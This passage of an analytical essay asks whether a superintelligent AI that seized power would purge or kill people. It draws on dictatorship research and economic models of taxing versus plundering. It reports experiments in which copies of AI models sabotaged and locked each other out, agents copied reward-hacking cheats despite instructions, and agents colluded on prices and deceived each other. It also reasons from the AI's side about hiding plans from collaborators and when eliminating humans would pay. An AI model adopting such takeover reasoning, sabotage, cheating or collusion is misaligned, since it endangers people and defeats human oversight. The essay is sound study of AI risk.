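Having supporters can also give a ruler a reason to kill outsiders. Rulers have given followers the land, houses and jobs of people they had expelled or killed, and some have attacked minorities to please their supporters. An AI with no followers would not have this reason, though it is hard to say how much killing in history was done for it. But if an AI has another reason to remove people, not needing human enforcers makes killing more likely, because the AI does not have to maintain them or depend on their obedience.

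All of this assumes that an AI would have no insiders, but it might have some. It could run many copies of itself, delegate work to other systems, use human helpers or share power with other AIs.

### Copies of itself

A superintelligence would probably run as many copies at once. If the copies all wanted the same thing, they would be more like parts of one body than members of a coalition. Whether they would want the same thing depends on how their goals refer to the world.

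The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that identical copies of an AI could become rivals. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself. An exact copy would want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, so the two would compete for the same metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be the default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, and a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little.

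Copies of an AI would not have conflicting goals if, as in MIRI's example, the AI wanted a ball at the top of a hill. They would all want the same ball in the same place, whichever of them moved it. Training might also produce less self-centred goals than Salib expects, since developers often run many copies of a model at once and use all their results to adjust a single shared model. Nobody knows which kind of goal a superintelligence would have.

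Copies of the same model can come into conflict if they have different instructions. The AI company Anthropic tested this in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) by telling three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at the start. Over four hours, they came to treat each other as saboteurs. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own programs as someone else's.

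The researchers ran 120 such episodes with each of several models. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy forcing the others out or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though in some of these one copy had first locked out the others. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up their assigned task.

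The researchers had given these copies incompatible tasks, which a superintelligence would presumably avoid doing to its own copies. The experiment shows only that running the same model does not guarantee cooperation. It gives some reason to expect that more capable copies would settle disputes better, but Anthropic warns that the more capable models did not consistently cooperate better and could take forceful action faster.

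Another of its findings is that copies of an AI in similar situations tend to make the same choice, which suggests that a revolt by copies would differ from a human coup. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to a branch of their project. In a repeated game where each could cooperate or betray the others, they all began betraying at the same time. Human plotters must find out who supports them, and a purge can work by removing the few who are disloyal. If one copy of an AI had a reason to rebel, most of the others might have it too, and removing a few would not help.

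Coalition politics would therefore return only if the AI's copies had separate goals or their goals diverged over time. The AI would then have a reason to purge the copies whose goals had changed, which it could do by shutting them down or restoring an earlier version. People would be victims of such a purge only if one group of copies treated them as allies of another.

### Sub-agents that it cannot fully control

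An AI might also delegate work to systems that are not copies of itself, such as specialists in running factories or defending its computers. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that this could stop an AI from seeking power, because it would have the same problem controlling its sub-agents that people have controlling it.

Gans models a world in which any agent can take everything that a weaker agent has. An AI starts with no power and wants to make as many paper clips as it can. He then makes two assumptions:

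- the AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals;
- gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power.

If the paper-clip AI switched on an AI that specialises in gaining power, it would have created something stronger than itself with a different goal. The specialist would take all the resources, including its creator's, and use them to gain more power. The paper-clip AI would then make no paper clips, whereas without the specialist it could make at least some. It therefore leaves the specialist switched off and trades with people for its materials. It can still use an AI that specialises in research, because that AI has no power of its own and the paper-clip AI can withhold resources from it.

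Gans doubts that it would work for the AI to tell the specialist to hand over what it had won and then shut down. The specialist could never be certain that its job was finished, and it could not turn itself back on after shutting down, so it would have a reason to keep running and gathering power. A dictator has a similar problem when he gives a general enough troops to win a war and then wants them back.

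The first assumption is the weak point. If an AI could become more powerful by changing itself while keeping its original goal, it would not need a separate specialist, and in Gans's model it could then take everything. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could change itself this way. Salib calls Gans's assumptions contestable but reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Thompson (2026), by contrast, assumes for the sake of argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a superintelligence is strong enough to control any sub-agent.

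If Gans is right, there is no takeover and therefore no purge. But an AI could take power with sub-agents that it controls well, though not perfectly. Those sub-agents would be in much the same position as a dictator's generals. Gans's model can't describe what would happen next, because it does not allow weaker agents to join forces against a stronger one, as members of a coalition do.

Unlike a dictator, the AI could test a sub-agent in simulated situations, limit its computing power, or replace it with a fresh copy in minutes. It would therefore have less need to purge sub-agents on suspicion, and any it did purge would be software, not people. Salib cautions that the goals a system picks up in training are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret, so an AI might find its sub-agents just as hard to understand as people find today's models. A superintelligence might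 solve that problem, but it could need help from sub-agents before it did.

### Whether sub-agents would obey

Sub-agents could also bring back the risk that enforcers will refuse an order to kill people. Developers already train models to refuse many harmful requests, and some of that training might survive for a time if a superintelligence took over systems that people had built. But the superintelligence could retrain those systems or build its own, so their refusals would probably protect people only briefly.

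Recent experiments suggest that the obedience of today's AI agents depends partly on what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single session of an AI model. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to cheat by writing code just to pass the test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

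Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. When a shared record showed agents that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of them cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record showed only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after seeing a sentence explaining that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who did not see it.

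Rejecting the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. According to Vaid, accepting a cheat seems to give other agents permission to cheat, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and placed one cheat in each. When honest agents said nothing, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate was 12 percent after three rounds.

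Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved the cheat. After a single warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one the system had accepted. This resembles what Singh describes among soldiers, who watch for signs of which side has authority before deciding what to do. If an AI ruler's sub-agents behaved the same way, a few objectors might have little influence after the ruler had visibly approved an action, and one act of disobedience could spread quickly if the ruler's own checks let it through.

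Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat more may depend on the task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

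We can infer very little about a superintelligence from these results. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to overthrow anyone, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A superintelligence could also design its sub-agents to ignore each other's example. But the experiments do show that a system's good behaviour when working alone is weak evidence of how a group of such systems will behave. That would be a problem for any ruler, human or AI, who relied on them as enforcers.

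### Human collaborators during a takeover

People who helped an AI take power would be the closest match to a dictator's coalition. They might give it access to computers, money or weapons, or do physical work for it while it still needed human labour. Some might help knowingly, in return for a promised share of power. Others might believe the AI was working for them, like the coup-makers in Forethought's report whose systems turn out to be misaligned.

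Collaborators who knew what they were helping the AI do would have real influence over it. They could expose the AI, cut off its access or demand guarantees, and many would presumably refuse to help it kill their own families. While it needed them, the AI would have a strong reason to avoid killing people, or at least to hide any intention of doing so. But it would also have a reason to keep its helpers from learning about each other and about the whole plan, because they couldn't bargain as a group without knowing they were part of one.

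The people an AI still needed would lose influence as machines took over their work. In terms of Sudduth's model, they would be strong now but weak later, so the AI could wait until it no longer needed them.

Some engineers who had worked on the AI would remain dangerous even then, because they might know its weaknesses, have an old copy of it, or be able to build another. They would be among the first people it had reason to remove, much as Gaafar Nimeiry turned on officers who had helped him seize power in Sudan. An AI's promise to spare them would be hard to believe, since they could not enforce it afterwards. If enough people understood this in advance, an AI might struggle to recruit knowing collaborators. But human conspirators have often made the mistake of helping someone who later turned on them, so this is not much protection.

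### Other AIs of similar strength

Svolik's account fits best if several AIs of about equal strength shared power. No court would have authority over them, and each would have to worry that another was secretly getting stronger. If one fell behind for a while but seemed likely to catch up, the others would have the same reason to act that Sudduth attributes to dictators. That kind of purge would target AIs, but people could still die in the conflict, or be killed by one AI to weaken another that depended on them.

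AIs might also find ways to govern themselves. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that they could start with small joint actions such as strikes, then pool money through digital currencies, vote online, and use cyberattacks to punish members who broke the rules. Eventually they might have police forces and taxes. He is writing about AIs with roughly human abilities, and he expects his analysis not to apply to systems so far ahead of people that they would lose almost nothing in a conflict. AIs evenly matched with each other could still need such arrangements, even if people were no threat to them.

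Competition between AIs could help people. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare but wants the zinc that people produce. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, an AI that takes too much will lose its future supply, so each AI takes less. This depends on whether people can leave, whether the AIs want what people produce, and whether the AIs actually compete.

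Experiments with current models give some reason to doubt that they would. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't talk, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found that agents based on language models tended to cooperate in two standard economic games, though the results varied with the model and the instructions. In one of the games, firms choose how much to produce, and cooperation between them comes at their customers' expense. People in Thompson's scenario would be in the customers' position, and they would gain nothing by moving from one AI to another if the AIs had agreed on how much to take.

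Other experiments have found more conflict. The agents in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) managed industry, armies and natural resources in a simulated world. They deceived each other even without permission to lie, and attacked more often when they could see how their neighbours were doing. Announcing attacks in advance made agents less likely to die out but did not reduce the fighting. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, describes agents that lied about who they were and manipulated a group to eliminate rivals. Researchers chose the goals and rules in all of these studies, so the results are a poor guide to what superintelligent systems would do if they set their own.

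Even AIs that distrusted each other might agree to prevent humanity from building another superintelligence, because it could challenge them all. But an AI that was falling behind the others might have a reason to protect human chipmakers and engineers, who could help it recover. Its rivals would then have an additional reason to remove those people.

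## What a purge costs the one who purges: military competence and human labour

A dictator who removes his best generals has to fight his next war without them. This loss is part of *k*, the cost of a purge in Sudduth's model, and it sometimes deters rulers from purging. A superintelligence that killed people would lose workers but not generals, because people would not command its forces. How much the loss of workers mattered would depend on whether machines could do the same work.

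### What dictators lose with their officers

During the purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938, Stalin's secret police arrested more than half of the Soviet Union's roughly 1,850 officers of general's rank. They executed at least 780, including three of the five most senior. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, collected these officers' biographies to find out whom Stalin had chosen. Among men of the same rank, those who were younger or who had reached a high rank in the tsar's army were much more likely to be victims. Zakharov and Sonin treat both as signs of ability, since an officer who reaches a rank early has usually earned faster promotion. After Germany invaded in 1941, the army needed able commanders and promoted younger officers more often than older ones.

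The arrests did not closely follow the chain of command. Many former subordinates of Marshal Tukhachevsky, the best-known victim, survived. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin was removing men who might become dangerous rather than reacting to a plot.

Age is an indirect measure of ability, however. A young general also has more years left to build a following, which would worry a dictator even if the general were mediocre. Zakharov and Sonin describe the link they draw between the purge and the defeats of 1941 as a correlation.

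Comparisons between countries support this. Narang and Talmadge's *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* found that governments that coup-proofed their armed forces were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after allowing for regime type and material strength. Coup-proofing means organising the armed forces so that a coup is hard to carry out, and it includes much besides purges. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, Narang and Talmadge checked, for example, whether an intelligence service watched the army and whether officers and civilian leaders had a regular forum for exchanging information. Their result is therefore better evidence about distrusting an army than about dismissing generals.

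Sudduth explains that officers who are able to win battles could also organise a conspiracy, so a nervous ruler replaces them with loyal but less able men. The survivors learn to tell him what he wants to hear. Frequent dismissals also prevent commanders from getting to know their troops and each other. Saddam Hussein ran Iraq's army this way until he realised that he could lose his position if he lost the war with Iran. He then began promoting officers on merit and encouraged his commanders to communicate and train, and the army's performance improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988. The loss of competence can therefore restrain a dictator, but it restrained Saddam only when a foreign enemy threatened his rule.

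A purge doesn't always weaken a government against its enemies. *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (Braithwaite and Sudduth 2016) studies dictatorships that had already been through a civil conflict. Removing top officers was associated with a 75 percent lower relative risk of renewed fighting the following year, while purges in general had no clear effect. Braithwaite and Sudduth suggest that a ruler who has just watched his officers fight knows which ones he can do without, and that rebels take the dismissals as a sign of strength. But if rulers purge mainly when they are already secure, as Sudduth found elsewhere, their security could explain both the purges and the lower risk of fighting.

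### China's purges and the risk of war

Xi Jinping has removed most of China's high command, so governments now have a practical reason to ask how much a purge weakens an army. A weaker army makes war less attractive to a leader, but a purge also removes the people who could punish him for starting a war and losing it.

Sudduth describes both effects. Argentina's junta removed President Leopoldo Galtieri after he lost the Falklands War, and the prospect of such punishment makes other leaders more careful. By 1990 Saddam had little to fear from his own side, and he invaded Kuwait without seriously consulting his generals. He suffered a crushing defeat but stayed in power for more than a decade. But leaders planning a war rarely dismiss experienced commanders just before it. Sudduth doesn't predict which effect will be stronger in China.

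In *The Danger in the Middle*, Wuthnow (2026) notes that 29 of the 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023 had held senior operational commands. He therefore expects that for a year or two China will be less able to plan and fight a war. He thinks the danger will be greatest in the late 2020s and early 2030s, when he expects Xi to have installed commanders who are better educated and have more experience of joint operations than the men they replaced, but who have less power to object to an order to attack.

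On this view, the loss of officers delays a war but does not prevent it. The forecast depends on the new commanders being as capable as Wuthnow expects. There is reason to doubt that they will be, since *Why Xi’s Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA’s Effectiveness* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that Xi's reforms put loyalty ahead of the independent judgement commanders need in a modern war.

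### Why an AI would lose workers and not officers

A superintelligence that ran its own machines would fight a rival AI with its own planning, computing power and weapons, so killing every general in the world would not make its plans worse. It would also have no frightened officers to mislead it about the state of its forces, although unreliable sub-agents might.

People would still matter to the AI because they mine ore, repair power lines and make chips. A dictator may lose the skill of a few hundred commanders in a purge, but an AI that killed everyone while it still depended on human labour would lose the work of a large part of the world's economy.

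A dictator can't easily purge dangerous officers without weakening his army, because the qualities that make an officer useful also make him dangerous. Any replacement who is good enough to win a war is also good enough to stage a coup. Chip engineers would be in a similar position during the dependent period. They would be among the people an AI most needed, because they made the chips it ran on, and among those it had most reason to fear, because they could also make chips for a rival AI.

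But unlike a dictator, the AI could stop depending on potential rivals. If it controlled machines that did the engineers' work, it would have chips without needing the engineers. It could also put those machines in place before removing anyone, whereas Xi dismissed his commanders first and must now find replacements.

### What would happen to an AI that killed everyone too early

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. Its data centres take electricity from a grid that people run and repair. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do its computing last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and only a few companies in different parts of the world can carry out each step. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge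 in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. Without all these people, the AI would probably run out of power long before its GPUs wore out.

A superintelligence might work out how to do everything itself, but AI Impacts argues that without practice it could not be confident of this and would be staking its future on untested skills. Practising would warn people, because a company would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid more easily than it would notice an AI lying about its goals. The AI could try to persuade or force the relevant experts to work for it, but they are numerous and live in many countries.

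The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI that cared only about the next hour might not mind destroying itself, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

A commenter on the argument agreed that an AI would need people for some time after it began seeking power. But he thought AI Impacts had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and had missed obvious ways to make it easier. An AI could, for example, store spare chips, run on a small part of the world's hardware, or keep alive the people it needed.

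The point about detection also has a weakness. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which evaluates AI systems, expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their operations as fast as they can because it will be profitable. An AI would then not need to practise chipmaking in secret, because its owners would pay for the practice and welcome the results.

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings, mines for high-purity quartz, and factories to turn the quartz into silicon wafers and the wafers into chips. It would also have to find new materials and energy sources when the old ones ran short. Misaligned AIs would have to reach this point before killing the last people, she writes, or they would be "taking themselves down with us".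 She adds that AIs might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

An AI's need for human labour would protect only the people whose work it needed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Even 80 million would be about 1 percent of humanity. The true number is larger, because chip engineers depend on farmers, doctors and teachers, and few of them would keep working for an AI that had killed their families. The number would shrink as machines took over more jobs. Cotra worries most about the stage when an AI needs only a few thousand or a few hundred people, since it could then manage with a small group of volunteers or captives.

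### How far machines have come by the end of 2026

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee has watched other robots spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he wrote about a small delivery robot that already worked well on pavements and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots are still uncommon. A humanoid robot would also have to be cheap, last for years and be easy to repair. Lee thinks going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of them could take 10 to 20 years. Until then, he expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire someone to do the rest, in person if it has to be done at a particular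 place, such as a mine in Chile.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge by then, since chip production is so valuable. An AI that learned quickly could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

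Cotra said she would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stood still over the next few years, but it has continued to advance. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into a robot's movements. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), compares the model with the earlier system and reports that success rates rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

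The company also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed, and succeeded 96 percent of the time. But *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that this was a proof of concept and that the company did not publish the number of attempts, the task time or the line speed. A robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs a person nearby, as Lee would expect.

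General-purpose language models can operate robots too, and Anthropic found in 2026 that they are improving quickly. They mostly fail when they have to move each joint themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained in advance. Google DeepMind divided the work similarly at Mercedes-Benz, where one model kept track of the job and another moved the arms and hands.

Lee doubts that robots can match the human hand, with its many touch sensors. Recent results weaken this objection. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday tasks describes how robots mastered them within months. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the robots learned both using only cameras and more demonstrations.

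These results provide little evidence about cost, durability and repair, which Lee considers at least as important. A factory demonstration also leaves out the mines, refineries, toolmakers and roads that supply the factory. Robots are learning manual skills faster than sceptics expected, but AI still depends on people at almost every stage of its production.

### A ruler that taxes instead of plundering

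An AI that could take anything it wanted might still choose to leave people working. The economist Mancur Olson made the same point about bandits. A bandit passing through takes everything, because he gains nothing from what he leaves behind. A bandit who settles and rules the area takes only part of each harvest, so the farmers have a reason to plant again. Olson called this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest.

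Thompson applies this idea to a superintelligence that has no rivals and that people cannot flee or punish. Every year the AI can either plunder people, taking everything they have produced, or tax them, taking only part. The model has four quantities.

- *S* is what the AI gets in the year when it plunders.
- *s* is what it gets in each later year, when people have little reason or ability to produce.
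- *T* is what it gets every year from a tax that leaves people able and willing to work.
- *δ*, the discount factor, is how much the AI values something next year compared with the same thing now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient AI has a higher *δ*.

Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) to the AI. Plundering is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later year, which comes to *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and rearranging shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing if

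*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by not taking everything, and the left-hand side is what it would lose later by plundering, discounted by a year.

Suppose that plunder yields *S* = 10 at once and *s* = 1 in each later year, while taxing yields *T* = 4 every year. Let *δ* be the weight the AI gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Taxing then wins if 9*δ* ≥ 6, so *δ* must be at least about 0.67. An AI with a *δ* of 0.9 would value taxing at 40 and plunder at 19, so it would tax. An AI with a *δ* of 0.5 would value taxing at 8 and plunder at 11, so it would plunder. If the AI killed everyone and had nothing to replace their work, *s* would be 0, and taxing would win whenever *δ* is at least 0.6. Killing people is therefore worse for the AI than robbing them.

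Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure. If such a system became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to hold back.

Being taxed by a superintelligence could still be terrible. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery. An owner who wanted to get the most work out of people over many years might give them food, medical care and education, but only as far as this increased their output.

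He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people and so doesn't care what they produce afterwards. People could protect themselves by producing only what they needed to live on, which would leave almost nothing to steal. An AI that wanted more would have to compensate them for it in advance, and would do so if the discounted value of the trade was at least as great as what it could get by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere.

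### When machines could take people's place

Thompson's calculation depends on people being the source of *T*. Suppose instead that the AI could remove people and use their land, energy and materials to run machines that yielded *m* a year, starting the next year. Seizing everything would then be worth *S* + *δm*/(1 − *δ*). In the numerical example, the AI does better by taxing people only if *δ* is at least 6/(10 − *m*).

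| Yearly yield of machines in people's place (*m*) | Lowest *δ* at which the AI taxes people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | None |

Once machines yield as much as the tax, seizure is worth more than taxation at every value of *δ*, because the AI gets more than the tax in the first year and at least as much every year after. Patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, then works against them. If *m* = 5, seizure is worth 55 and taxation 40 to an AI with a *δ* of 0.9, compared with 505 and 400 at a *δ* of 0.99. Building the machines would use some resources at first, but a patient AI would accept that for a permanently higher yield.

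This calculation assumes that the machines need the land and energy people are using. If there were enough for both, the AI could have the machines and still collect the tax, and replacing people would gain it nothing in later years.

Thompson replies in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it because your own time is more useful elsewhere. A superintelligence might be better than people at producing zinc but still leave the work to them, so that it could use its computing power on engineering problems that only it could solve.

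Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 10 kilograms of zinc or 100 engineering designs, while a person can produce 1 kilogram of zinc and no designs. To replace the person's kilogram, the machine would have to stop designing for six minutes, and the AI would lose 10 designs. If the number of machines is fixed, the AI gains by leaving the zinc to people, even though the machine is ten times better at producing it.

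However, a person also needs food, space and energy. If the AI could use the same resources to run another machine for more than six minutes, it would get more than 10 designs from them, and employing the person would be a waste. Comparative advantage protects people while the AI is short of machines and can't quickly build more, but not once it can turn the resources that support a person into a machine that is worth more.

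A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* makes a general version of this objection, arguing that people have a comparative advantage "only in theory" if AIs can do everything people do with fewer physical resources. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes a 2025 model by Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. That cost may fall below what a person needs to live on. In a market economy, people whose wages fell that low could live on savings or public support, but an AI that gave no weight to their welfare would have no reason to provide either.

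Yudkowsky and Soares object in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, which amounts to saying that *m* will exceed *T*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another of the book's online supplements, they also write that the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources". If it did, there would be no spare land or energy, and people would compete with machines for everything they used.

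In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) disputes the related claim that the strong never trade with the weak because they can do everything better and take whatever they want. She thinks this is broadly wrong as an explanation of why people don't trade with ants. People are much more useful trading partners than ants because they can understand instructions and keep agreements. This could make *T* quite high for an AI that still had uses for people, but *m* could be higher still, since machines can follow instructions too.

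The evidence doesn't show how soon *m* would overtake *T*, or whether it would do so in every kind of work at once. Replacing software engineers might become worthwhile years before replacing plumbers. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about a mature superintelligence that can build whatever machines it wants. Thompson's model better describes an AI that has won control but lacks robots, and it gives a good reason to expect restraint from such an AI.

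Thompson briefly considers an AI that no longer needs anything people produce. He writes that it would have little reason to steal from them, but that its activities might harm them in other ways, as pollution does. People might then pay it to do less harm, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But it is hard to see what they could pay with, since such an AI would want only what it could not more easily make or take for itself.

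### Adding the danger of a rival AI

In Thompson's model, people can work or refuse to work, but they can't build a second superintelligence, so the AI is in no danger of losing power. This leaves out the motive for killing people that most resembles a dictator's, which is to stay in power.

We can model the danger as a yearly chance *r* that people build a rival AI that permanently ends the first AI's income. Taxing people is then worth *T*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *r*)). With *T* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, this is 40 when *r* is zero, as before. It falls to about 28 when *r* is 5 percent and about 14 when *r* is 20 percent.

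Suppose the AI could instead kill everyone and rely on machines that yield 1 a year, a quarter of the tax. Counting the 10 seized at the start, this is worth 19 at a *δ* of 0.9, and nobody is left to build a rival. The AI would do better by killing people if *r* were above roughly 12 percent. At a *δ* of 0.99, that threshold falls to roughly 3 percent, because a patient AI has more future income to lose. The danger of a rival AI can therefore outweigh the value of human labour even when people are much more productive than the machines that would replace them.

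These figures are invented, and they leave out ways to guard against a rival AI without killing anyone. If the AI could bring *r* close to zero by, say, taking away people's advanced chips, it could also keep most of the tax. The example also assumes that the AI can survive on its machines alone. During the dependent period it can't, so killing everyone would end the AI's own existence as well as the tax. No danger from people could make that worthwhile for an AI with long-term goals, unless it was about to lose everything anyway.

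### Postponement, and how long it might last

The need for human labour would permanently prevent killing only if people remained worth more to the AI than any other use of the resources they consumed. That might happen if robots never became as cheap and durable as human bodies, which Lee considers possible but not likely. A superintelligence would have a reason to develop such robots and would be better able than people to do it. The need for labour would therefore probably only delay the killing of most of humanity.

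A dictator depends on the people he might purge for longer than an AI would. As long as he has foreign enemies, he needs competent officers, who can also overthrow him. Saddam repeatedly had to choose between guarding against foreign enemies and guarding against a coup. An AI would face a comparable choice only until its machines could do the work it needed humans for.

The delay could be valuable to people because, while an AI needs them, they can refuse to work and may still be able to retrain it or shut it down. People partly control how long the delay lasts. When companies completely automate a power station or chip factory, the AIs that run it become less dependent on human workers, whatever goals those AIs turn out to have.

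Once an AI no longer depended on humans, it would lose a strong reason not to kill them, although this would not by itself give it a reason to do so.

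## Better surveillance: whether knowing more leads to fewer killings

In August 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the Soviet secret police, ordered his officers to arrest several categories of people with links to Poland, including former prisoners of war and political refugees. The order described a huge Polish spy network that did not exist. Over about the next fifteen months, the officers sentenced about 140,000 people and executed about 111,000 of them. They had no good way to tell a spy from a railway worker born in Warsaw, so they arrested people by category.

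A superintelligence would probably know far more about people than any secret police force has. If rulers kill innocent people because they can't identify their real opponents, an AI that could identify its opponents might kill far fewer people. But it might also find opponents whom a less informed ruler would have missed.

### Why fear hides what a ruler wants to know

People under a dictator often express support they don't feel. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in *Now Out of Never* (1991) he uses it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his account, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before that person will join.

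Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first protests whatever the others do, but that brings participation to only 10 percent, so nobody follows. If the second person's threshold drops from 20 to 10 percent, that person joins too. Participation reaches 20 percent, the third person joins, and the protest grows until nine of the ten are taking part. At the start of both cases, a secret policeman would see one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens.

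Frightening people more makes this problem worse. The harder a dictator punishes disloyalty, the better people hide it, and the less he knows how much support he has. Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, named this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert, 2023) describes the result as a permanent state of incomplete information that the regime imposes on itself.

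### When good work protects nobody

Montagnes and Wolton (2019), in *Mass purges*, built a mathematical model that shows when officials can't prove their loyalty by working hard. In the model, an autocrat has many subordinates, each with a separate project. Some share his aims, but he can't see which. These subordinates work harder than the others because they value their projects' success for its own sake.

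The autocrat first decides how violently to treat the people he purges. His subordinates then choose how hard to work, and their projects succeed or fail. Finally, he decides what proportion of those who failed, and what proportion of those who succeeded, to replace with newcomers.

When the violence is mild, the dictator purges only officials who failed. As it increases, everyone works harder out of fear, so success becomes weaker evidence of loyalty. The figures below are invented to show the effect and assume that a third of the officials are loyal.

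| | Mild purge | Violent purge |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal officials who succeed | 50% | 95% |
| Disloyal officials who succeed | 25% | 70% |
| Loyal share of those who succeeded | 50% | 40% |
| Loyal share of those who failed | 25% | 8% |

If 45 percent of the available newcomers are loyal, the autocrat in the mild purge should keep everyone who succeeded. In the violent purge, a newcomer is more likely to be loyal than an official with a perfect record, so the autocrat has a reason to purge successful officials too. Montagnes and Wolton find that autocrats purge successful officials only if the newcomers are better on average than the people they would replace, and if the autocrat loses little by using violence and by replacing officials.

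Montagnes and Wolton suggest that Stalin's purges may have met these conditions, since Soviet schools produced hundreds of thousands of graduates between 1928 and 1938 who were more loyal to him than their elders were. Stalin complained that saboteurs "disguise themselves by over-fulfilling the plan". Montagnes and Wolton think the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938 may have made people work harder, but was badly suited to finding hidden enemies.

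More violence doesn't always lead to more dismissals, because frightened officials fail less often. Stalin's party expelled between 5 and 22 percent of its members in a single purge in the 1930s. Mao's party, whose campaigns were much milder and more predictable, expelled between 9 and 23 percent.

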